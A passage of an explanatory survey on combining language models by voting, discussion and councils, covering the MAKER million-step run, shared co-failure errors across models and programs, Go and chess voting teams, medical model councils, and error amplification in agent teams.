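In a second test, about 450 people guessed the audience ratings of upcoming films, on a scale up to 100. For all three films that Mattei and Garreau plot, larger crowds had a smaller squared error. Mattei and Garreau also tried two loss functions that flatten out for large errors, so that being off by 40 points counts hardly more than being off by 30. By those measures, larger crowds did worse on two of the three films, the ones where the whole crowd's average was more than ten points off. A cap on losses, like the one chess studies put on engine evaluations, also flattens the loss for large errors, so the guarantee doesn't cover capped scores.

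### A million steps without an error

Voting helps most when errors are already rare but a single one ruins the whole task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built for this situation. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading language models that wrote out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

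MAKER splits the task into single moves and calls the model separately for each one. Each call contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that completely determines the next move. The model replies with that move and the resulting position, and the software passes both to the next call, so the model never has to process a long history of earlier moves.

For each move, the software keeps sampling answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other. In the simplest case, the right answer, with probability 1 − *p*, races against one wrong answer, with probability *p*. Every sequence of votes that ends in victory for the right answer contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping all the votes turns it into a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and multiplies its probability by (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror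 image,

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ).

(Meyerson and colleagues use the letter *p* for the chance of a *right* answer, so their version has the fraction upside down.) The chance of getting through *s* steps without an error is this number to the power *s*. With a success rate of 0.99 per answer, the results for a million steps are:

| Lead required, *k* | Chance of an error per step | Chance of no error in a million steps | Average votes per step |
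|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

About one extra vote per step raises the chance of a perfect run from roughly one in three to 99%. Raising the required lead, *k*, by one divides the error rate by 99, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. On an ordinary test of single moves, voting would look like a small improvement, from 99% to almost 100%.

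The formula also shows why the steps have to be small. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves at the same error rate, only about one answer in 23,000 would be free of errors, which is too few for a vote to work.

MAKER also discards suspicious answers before they count as votes. The software rejects any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, and samples another. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers. Long answers were too rare to affect the overall error rate much. But without the filter, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and the filter removed many of these double errors.

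For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning. They measured its error rate on a sample of steps and calculated that *k* = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. By the formula, *k* = 3 gives that chance only if the error rate is no more than about 0.36% per answer. The run completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. One perfect run can't confirm the 95% figure, but a perfect run would have been extremely unlikely without the votes.

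Most steps needed only three or four votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. In the sample of wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 when it should have moved disk 2. Two of these answers contained the same wrong move but described the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as separate answers. If it had compared only the moves, it would have added their votes together against the right answer.

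*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of a general principle that long chains of reasoning become reliable if each step is checked separately. The paper's theory doesn't cover debates between agents, because an agent's message can be persuasive and wrong. MAKER avoids this problem because it uses a separate ensemble for each step, not a team whose agents exchange messages.

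### Tasks that resist the method

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code also solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether a language model can carry out a known plan without slips. It suits their method unusually well because the strategy comes with the task, every step has exactly one right answer, and software can tell whether two answers agree. The researchers also knew every right answer in advance, which let them measure the error rate and choose *k*.

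Few tasks that people want AI agents to do are like this. Writing a legal brief or planning a treatment has no agreed list of small steps, and choosing the steps is often the hard part. Two good paragraphs on the same point will rarely match word for word, so the votes are split among different wordings unless another model judges which answers mean the same, and that model can be wrong too. People who can't check a step also can't measure its error rate, so they can only guess what *k* should be.

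Small steps also don't help if the most common answer to one of them is wrong. Meyerson and colleagues state the condition that no wrong answer may be more likely than the right one. In a long task, this condition can fail at many steps, and a larger *k* makes an error at such a step more certain. It can also fail when choosing a chess move. In the illustration above, with 55% of votes for the decent move and 40% for the best one, a race to a lead of three between those two moves would go to the decent move 72% of the time. Narrower questions, such as whether a move leaves a piece undefended, have a single answer that anyone can check, and a vote on those might catch many blunders.

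Meyerson and colleagues have begun to extend the method to tasks without a given plan. In a preliminary version, some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, and others vote on the proposals. With enough votes, this version correctly multiplied every test pair of five-digit numbers and 95% of the six-digit pairs. But multiplication also has exact answers and well-known intermediate steps, so these results don't show whether the method would work where several different answers are acceptable.

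## Errors that all members make together

A vote corrects an error only when most of the voters avoid it. Suppose three voters are each wrong in 1% of cases, and in 0.1% of cases something misleads all three at once. For each voter's total to come to 1%, the chance of an error in the remaining cases has to be about 0.9%. If those other errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.00901² − 2 × 0.00901³) ≈ 0.00124,

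or 0.12% of cases, which is four times the rate for fully independent voters. Adding voters shrinks the second term but leaves the first untouched.

| Voters | Vote wrong, all errors independent | Vote wrong, shared failure in 0.1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| Very many | 0% | 0.1% |

The usual measure of dependence is the *correlation* between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both voters err on exactly the same cases. Here it is only 0.10, so it hardly shows the problem. The relevant measure here is the *co-failure rate*, the share of cases on which every member is wrong.

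### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the output that the majority of the programs produce. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

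Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. Six versions never failed on the million tests, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of them. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with an expected total of less than one if failures were independent.

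Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary oversights. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by computing the angle at one of them. The points are on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Each common fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching is not an obvious explanation. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless, and they warned that other applications might behave differently. Advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

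Eckhardt and Lee worked out a theory of such failures in the same period. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two programmers who work separately will both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. For example, if programs never fail on 99% of inputs and fail half the time on the other 1%, each program fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs then fail together on 0.25% of inputs, 100 times the rate if their failures were independent, even though the programmers worked separately. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs written by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if the inputs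 that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software on which lives depend, because the required failure rates are too low.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Forty-eight of their programs passed the 200-test screening, and 27 of these never failed in the million tests that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle sometimes contains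 them.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 combinations of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst combination only 419 times. But the 5,452 combinations that failed at all did so 416 times on average, very close to the maximum of 419. Voting therefore removed the disastrous errors peculiar to one program, but nearly all the remaining failures seem to come from one shared set of tests.

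### A ceiling on what selection can achieve

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that anyone planning to combine models should measure the co-failure rate, β, directly. No rule that outputs one of the members' answers can be more accurate than 1 − β. Such rules include a vote, a *router* that picks a model for each question, and a *cascade* that sends each question to a cheap model first and passes doubtful ones to a stronger model.

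On a share β of cases every member's answer is wrong, so any selection rule has an error rate of at least β. A perfect selector, which found a right answer whenever any member had one, would have an error rate of exactly β. The most any selection rule can gain over the best single member is therefore that member's error rate minus β.

The same proof works for catastrophic errors. If every move that the members propose in a position loses 400 centipawns or more, no vote among those moves can avoid a blunder. The proof doesn't apply to rules that create a new answer. For example, averaging estimates of 90 and 110 can give a correct 100, and agents in a discussion may reach an answer that none of them had at first. For a discussion, the ceiling depends on the agents' final answers.

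Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, and Chen shows that pairs do not contain enough information. In the following example, each of four cases is equally likely:

| Case | Wrong voters, pattern A | Wrong voters, pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | First only |
| 2 | First and second | Second only |
| 3 | First and third | Third only |
| 4 | Second and third | All three |

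In both patterns, each voter is wrong half the time, and any two voters are wrong together in one case out of four. Independent errors would coincide at the same rate, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Any statistic computed from pairs is therefore the same for both patterns, but the co-failure rate is 0 in pattern A and 1/4 in pattern B.

The example also shows a limit of the co-failure rate. A majority vote is wrong in three cases out of four under pattern A, which has no co-failures, but in only one out of four under pattern B. A low co-failure rate means that at least one member usually has the right answer, but a vote may still not select it. Someone who has every member's answers to a graded set of questions can avoid this problem by computing how often the planned rule for combining answers fails.

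### What 67 models got wrong

Chen measured co-failure with models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main test was MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without answer options. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems. They all got the same 17 wrong, a co-failure rate of 5.2%.

For comparison, Chen fitted a *Gaussian copula*, a standard statistical model that here reproduces each member's error rate and, as closely as possible, the correlation between each pair's errors. It predicted a rate of 2.3%, or seven to eight problems. With only 17 observed events, the 95% interval for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, so the excess is probably real but its size is uncertain.

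Chen's explanation resembles the opening example. If a share π of questions defeats everyone, and each of *m* models otherwise errs independently with probability *a*, then

β = π + (1 − π)·*a*ᵐ.

As *m* grows, this falls towards π, while the copula's prediction falls towards zero. A simpler version of the copula matched the data for pairs, as it must, but its prediction for the full pool was too low by a factor of about 2.5.

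A wrong answer in the official key would also make it look as if all 67 models had failed a problem. This matters because the finding rests on 17 problems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, reports an audit that flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possible mistakes, although removing them changed the shared error only slightly. Chen also left out the "thinking" versions of models, which might solve some of the 17.

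| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Co-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% |

A faulty key is less likely in the programming result, because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct program passed the tests. But the result is based on only five events, and the interval runs from 2.6% to 17.6%.

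The science questions came from the same set in both formats, so the contrast between 0% and 12.7% suggests that answer options hide co-failure. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of 52 models will usually be right, if only by luck. A ceiling of 100% is then of little use, because the selector cannot identify which member was lucky. The comparison isn't clean, however, because the free-response pool was much smaller, which makes it easier for all members to fail. Five language models also graded the free-response answers by majority vote, and the number of questions that every member failed falls from 10 to 3 if one judge's approval is enough, or rises to 19 if all five must approve.

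### How alike are the errors of different models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the best-known large study, examined pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

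Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more when wrong, even after allowing for company and other shared features. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that leading models are converging in their errors. They partly acknowledge a less worrying explanation: the questions that strong models still miss may be those with an especially tempting wrong option, and the measure treats all wrong options alike.

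In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and recorded which tests each program failed. Stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, the opposite of the earlier finding on capability. Both findings can be true because the earlier study measured whether two models give the same wrong answer when both err, while this one measured whether they err on the same inputs.

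Shared errors removed most of the benefit of voting. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the average program passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, and a vote among five programs raised this to 91%. That is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and with five programs from one model the share was only 24%. Overlap was greater on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values. The overlap score rose from 2.04 to 3.39, but it also increases with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many tests of unusual inputs. Converted to correlations, the rise is roughly from 0.68 to 0.77. This increase is modest, but greater overlap makes a vote less likely to catch rare failures.

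Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of *effective votes*. For *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation ρ,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·ρ).

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, which is a debatable standard for ambiguous sentences. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

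The number of effective votes describes typical dependence among voters and can be badly misleading about rare errors. The five voters in the opening example have a correlation of 0.10, so they count as 3.6 effective votes. Yet their vote errs more than three times as often as a vote among three independent voters. The formula uses only correlations between pairs of voters, so it has the same limitation that Chen's example demonstrates.

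### How discussion can spread an error

Agents that talk before they vote can turn separate errors into shared ones. Take three agents that each err independently in 1% of cases, and suppose that in one discussion out of ten the other two simply adopt the first speaker's answer. The team is then wrong in

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.03% = 0.127%

of cases, four times the rate without conformity. Testing the agents one by one would not reveal this, because each agent's final answer is still wrong exactly 1% of the time.

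Members who share misleading evidence can also err together, even if none defers to another. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculate that if nine voters each err 20% of the time, their majority errs 1.96% of the time. If a misleading document or premise raises each voter's error rate to 80% in 10% of cases, the majority errs 11.57% of the time overall. In the chess team of Le Mercier and colleagues, all four agents relied on a single agent's analysis of each candidate move. An agent that overrated a terrible move could mislead the rest of the team, although the others could check the resulting position.

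But discussion can also lead to the right decision where a vote would not, for example when only one of four agents notices a threat. In the chess team's first run, most changes of the leading candidate during discussion were improvements.

The available results on the net effect are mixed. In the reanalysis by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents were right less often after a debate than when they simply voted on their first answers. Agents with right answers may sometimes have given way to a wrong majority or a persuasive argument, but average accuracy cannot establish the cause. In the later chess games, nearly all the worst-ranked moves already had majority support before the final vote. The agents may have talked one another into those moves, or they may have misjudged the positions in the same way from the start. Recording each agent's choice before it reads anything from the others would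 distinguish these explanations and preserve a set of independent votes to fall back on.

### When different members help

An obvious way to reduce shared errors is to combine models that are as different as possible. Tieman and Markou (2026) give the best evidence for this approach in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, as a sign of shared structure. They then chose ensembles of five models that were most dissimilar by this measure and tested them on other questions. These ensembles gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other ensembles of equal ability.

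Diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten. It had less effect on errors that all five members made, which fell by only 0.4 per 100 questions. Tieman and Markou suggest that current models have little diversity to exploit.

Choosing models from different families is a cruder method. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept the same false statement. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation is ρ,

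P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Pairs of models from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs within a family. Yet both models were wrong on 8.9% of false statements across families and 9.8% within them, and under a second way of reading the models' verdicts, pairs within a family were both wrong less often. The lower correlation made little difference partly because these models erred often, which made the first term large.

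When errors are rare, the second term is much larger than the first. With error rates of 1%, the same fall in correlation would cut joint errors from 0.37% to 0.27%, a reduction of more than a quarter. This reduction would be useful if the correlations hold for rarer errors, but 0.27% is still 27 times the rate for independent models. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found even higher correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

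Giving copies of one model different instructions seems to do very little to reduce the errors they share. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this approach on competition mathematics and rejected it, and in the programming study, changing the prompt had a negligible effect on which tests failed.

Diversity can also make the vote less accurate if it brings in weaker members. Suppose a strong model errs in 1% of cases and votes with two weaker ones that each err in 10%. Even if all errors are independent, the majority is wrong when both weak models are wrong (1%) or when the strong model and exactly one weak model are wrong (0.18%). The total is 1.18%, which is worse than the strong model's 1%. The weak models' error rates have to be below about 9% for the vote to help.

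Real ensembles are often less accurate than their best member. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models and found that, on hard questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Such comparisons somewhat overstate the best model's advantage when researchers use the same questions to identify it. Among models of similar ability, however, Chen found that three different models beat three samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average, though on MATH-500 the advantage was smaller and could have been chance.

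A member that detects what the others miss may be more useful as an alarm than as a voter, since the others would outvote it. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that used disagreement as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system so that backup procedures took over. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

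This kind of alarm needs a safe fallback. It also does not go off when every member makes the same error, so unanimous answers may be worth checking too. In the model of Krishnamaneni and Kurni, if each member is wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure, 24% of unanimous answers are wrong. If a reliable checker can review about a quarter of all cases, the remaining error rate is 10.0% when it reviews the closest votes and 6.7% when it starts with the unanimous ones.

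## Teams in other games, in medicine and in agent tasks

The first chess run suggested that a team can avoid disasters without improving its typical decisions, but the second run put that in doubt. Research on other teams may show whether the pattern is common. A study's usefulness here depends on whether it measured average quality, severe errors or both, and on which single system it compared with the team. Suppose three models give harmful advice in 5%, 20% and 35% of cases. A team that does so in 12% of cases does better than its members' average of 20%, but anyone who knows which model is best would get harmful advice less often by using that model alone.

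### Voting programs in Go, shogi and chess

Game programs voted on moves long before language models could play. In 2011, Obata, Sugiyama, Hoki and Ito published a method for programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, to choose moves by majority vote. In *Multi-agent Team Formation*, Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe (2013) asked whether different Go programs voting together could outplay copies of the strongest one.

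Their largest team had six members: Fuego (the strongest), three other programs and two weaker variants of Fuego. Each member proposed a move, and the team played the most popular one. Each team and each individual program played 1,000 games on a small 9×9 board against Fuego, the best member. Mixed teams raised the winning rate by up to 17% over Fuego alone and did up to 7% better than copies of Fuego. *A Detailed Analysis of a Multi-agent Diverse Team*, an extended version by Marcolino, Zhang and colleagues, added games with the colours reversed. Over both colours, with and without Fuego's library of openings, the mixed team was significantly better than the copies in two of four settings, with no significant difference in the other two.

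Even a draw with the copies is surprising. Fuego found the best move in 52% of test positions and the weakest member in only 26%. If all errors were independent, six copies of Fuego would find the best move 87% of the time and the mixed team 71%. But copies of Fuego tend to fail in the same positions. Each of the weaker programs found the best move more often than Fuego in 17% to 26% of positions, though many of these differences were small enough to be chance. Marcolino and colleagues illustrate the effect with five programs that each play four positions, where 1 means the right move:

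| Program | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No program is right in more than three positions, but in each position three of the five programs are right, so the majority vote is always right. A vote among copies of program A would still fail in position 2, however many there are.

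Winning rates measure average strength. For severe errors, the evidence is a close reading of three games by Chao Zhang, a coauthor and strong amateur player. In the first game, Zhang compared two candidate moves in each of five positions, and every program replayed each position 100 times. From the results, Marcolino and colleagues calculated how often each player would choose the worse move:

| Position | Fuego alone | Six copies of Fuego | Mixed team |
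|---|---|---|---|
| Move 11 | 51% | 73% | 57% |
| Move 23 (loses the game) | 14% | 4% | 0% |
| Move 45 | 76% | 98% | 28% |
| Move 63 (loses the game) | 29% | 26% | 7% |
| Move 75 | 16% | 21% | 5% |

At move 23, Fuego plays the losing move only occasionally, so even a team of Fuego copies usually outvotes it. At move 45, the worse move is Fuego's usual choice, so a team of copies almost certainly plays it. Both results fit the theory of voting. The mixed team would almost never lose the game at move 23 and would seldom lose it at move 63. But because Zhang looked for positions in which weaker programs preferred a better move than Fuego did, these results can show how a mixed team avoids a disaster but not how often it does.

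In 2023, Google DeepMind trained a team of AlphaZero chess players to play in different ways. The team solved twice as many hard puzzles as the ordinary AlphaZero, and picking a suitable player for each opening added 50 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 57% against the ordinary version. Puzzle scores are somewhat more relevant to severe errors than Elo is, because missing the only good move can decide a game. But people collect puzzles for their difficulty, so a puzzle score doesn't show how often a player blunders in ordinary games.

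### Councils of models on eye disease

Medicine allows a more direct test, because evaluators can grade how harmful a piece of advice is. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) measured both average quality and harm on 100 written cases of eye disease. They formed three councils of four models each: one of flagship commercial models, one of faster and cheaper commercial models, and one of open-weight models.

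Each member first wrote a diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps. It then ranked all four members' anonymized answers. Finally one member, the chair, read the answers and rankings and wrote the council's answer. The chair could write something that no member had proposed, so the council could still be right when every first answer was wrong.

| | Flagship | Fast | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
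| Correct diagnosis, council | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| Correct diagnosis, average member | 90.8% | 86.5% | 83.2% |
| Correct diagnosis, best member | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Harmful answer, council | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Harmful answer, average member | 22.5% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| Harmful answer, best member | 7% | 9% | 28% |

Misaghi and colleagues emphasise that all three councils clearly beat their average member on both measures. Compared with their best member, the councils had no advantage in diagnosis, and two of the three gave more harmful answers. The fast council avoided one harmful answer by GPT-5.2, its best member, but gave harmful answers in eight cases that GPT-5.2 had handled safely. A hospital that already knew which model was best would have gained little from using the first two councils and might have done worse.

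Luck in picking the best member probably doesn't explain the results for the two commercial councils, since a version of GPT-5.2 was the least harmful member in each.

### What harm remained

The judge called a harm severe if it could cost the patient an eye, permanent vision or their life. Misaghi and colleagues report severity as a share of the harmful answers, pooled over all councils and all single models. Converted to shares of *all* answers, the figures are:

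| Harm | Single models (1,200 answers) | Councils (300 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Moderate | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Severe | 4.7% | 2.0% |

Severe harm fell by more than half, and mild harm by about a third. This is the direction we would expect from the chess pattern, but the councils' 2.0% comes from only six answers, and the shift towards milder harm among harmful answers was not statistically significant. The comparison is also with the average member, because the severity figures are not split by model.

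Harm can come from an *omission*, which leaves out something the patient needs, or a *commission*, which recommends something dangerous. Pure omissions made up 60% of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 45% for single models. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that councils may overcorrect, dropping useful findings on which the members disagree. However, counting answers with both kinds of harm, only 13% of all the councils' answers contained a harmful omission, compared with 24% for their average member. Harmful commissions fell proportionally more, from 17% to 6%.

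Requiring agreement works better against errors of commission than against errors of omission. Suppose four team members each independently list a necessary step 60% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time. If the final answer keeps only steps that at least three members list, the dangerous step appears in 0.05% of answers, but the necessary one is missing from 52%, compared with 40% for a single member. If the answer keeps every step that anyone lists, the necessary step is missing from under 3% of answers, but the dangerous one appears in 19%. Chess doesn't have this trade-off, because a player must make exactly one move per turn.

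### How far to trust a model as judge

Claude Opus 4.6 graded all the answers against diagnoses and explanations written by eye specialists, and OpenAI's o4-mini graded them again as a check. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. It was 0.86 for the diagnosis and 0.60 for whether an answer was harmful. For the severity of the harm, which matters most for rare disasters, it was only 0.37, making severity one of the least reliable measures.

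The second judge was stricter, finding harm in 19%, 21% and 36% of the three councils' answers, compared with the first judge's 10%, 16% and 22%. All three councils still did better than their average member. But the second judge also rated the open-weight council (36%) worse than its best member, GLM 4.7 (32%), so there was no council that both judges found safer than its best member. The four-point gap is well within the margin of error.

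The judges also had to count a wrong diagnosis as harmful if it would lead to harmful treatment. The measures of accuracy and harm therefore overlap, and some of the fall in harm reflects better diagnoses.

### NOHARM and the final reviewer

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a larger test and expanded it in 2026. It has 100 cases based on real questions that doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants that differ in details that should not affect the advice. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had turned blue and had unstable blood pressure after an infusion of a cancer drug, but she wanted to continue the treatment. The stronger sample answer was to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. The weaker one was to go ahead with the infusion under extra medication and monitoring.

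Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. An action rated 7 or more is appropriate, so leaving it out is an omission. An action rated 3 or less is inappropriate, so recommending it is a commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 are equivocal. The distance from the middle of the scale gives the severity:

| Severity | Omitting an action rated | Recommending an action rated | Weight |
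|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Severe | 9 | 1 | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three raters graded it severe. By this standard, single systems made a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Wu and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of real injury. Their automatic grader often counts a step as omitted if the answer only implies it, and a doctor reading the answer might well supply that step.

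They then tested teams of leading models. In some, a model reviewed its own answer. In others, a second model revised the first one's work, or a final model merged several independent answers. They compared the teams with the best single model, which is much harder to beat than the average member. Teams did not always beat it, and the gains depended on a strong final reviewer. With the same final reviewer and team size, teams that mixed models from different providers scored 2.6 points higher than a model reviewing itself, but the choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix.

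These scores are a weighted *F1*, which combines two quantities. Precision is the weighted share of the recommended actions that were appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the answer included. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a case requires one action with a weight of 24 and three with a weight of 8 each. An answer that omits the first action has a recall of 24/48, or 0.5, and so does an answer that omits the other three. If all the recommended actions are appropriate, both answers have an F1 of 0.67, although only the first contains a severe error. A higher F1 therefore shows that the advice is better overall, but not that severe errors have become rarer.

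Wu and colleagues also studied teams of a person and a model in a randomised trial, in which 101 doctors answered cases with and without help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their answers, but the doctors left out many of the appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, their answers would have scored higher than both the ones they gave and GPT-5.4's. When most of the severe errors are omissions, a rule that keeps every member's suggestions can work better than one that requires agreement.

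### What "error amplification" measures

Teamwork could do more harm on long agent tasks, where one agent's mistake can mislead the next. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They used nine models and tested 260 combinations of model, task set and single-agent or team structure. In the main experiments, all members of a team ran on the same model, so the average member was as capable as the best.

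Kim, Gu and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. The *task-level* factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The *trace-level* factor estimates, from the text the agents produce while working, how much extra work their coordination failures cause. The widely quoted figure of 17.2 for teams of independent agents is a trace-level factor. The task-level column below follows from the average success rates.

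| Structure | Tasks completed | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. Kim, Gu and colleagues themselves put the task-level increase at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The result is also no evidence against voting, because the independent agents did not vote. The software joined their outputs without comparing them, so nothing could filter out a bad answer.

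The paper's regression, which predicts performance from the properties of the model, task and team, showed no clear effect of trace-level amplification (p = 0.66). Amplification seemed to matter more on tasks where a single agent already did well (p = 0.022), but this effect was not significant after the paper's correction for testing 19 effects. The regression could hardly have shown whether amplification affects performance, because each structure has one amplification value for all tasks. That leaves only five values, and the other measures of coordination also have one value per structure.

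The design has an advantage over the chess experiment because all structures had about the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt, so a team shouldn't be able to win just by reasoning more. But the paper also reports five times as many successes per thousand tokens for single agents as for teams with a coordinator and debate, although the two succeed about equally often. By that count, the teams must have used nearly five times as many tokens, so the equal budget presumably excludes some text, perhaps the messages between agents.

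The effect of teamwork depended heavily on the task. Teams with a coordinator raised success on financial analysis from 35% to 63%, because their agents could study filings, news and operations separately. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks in Minecraft. A single agent could craft an item in three steps, while a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, the effect was close to zero. Teams tended not to help when a single agent already completed more than about 45% of tasks.

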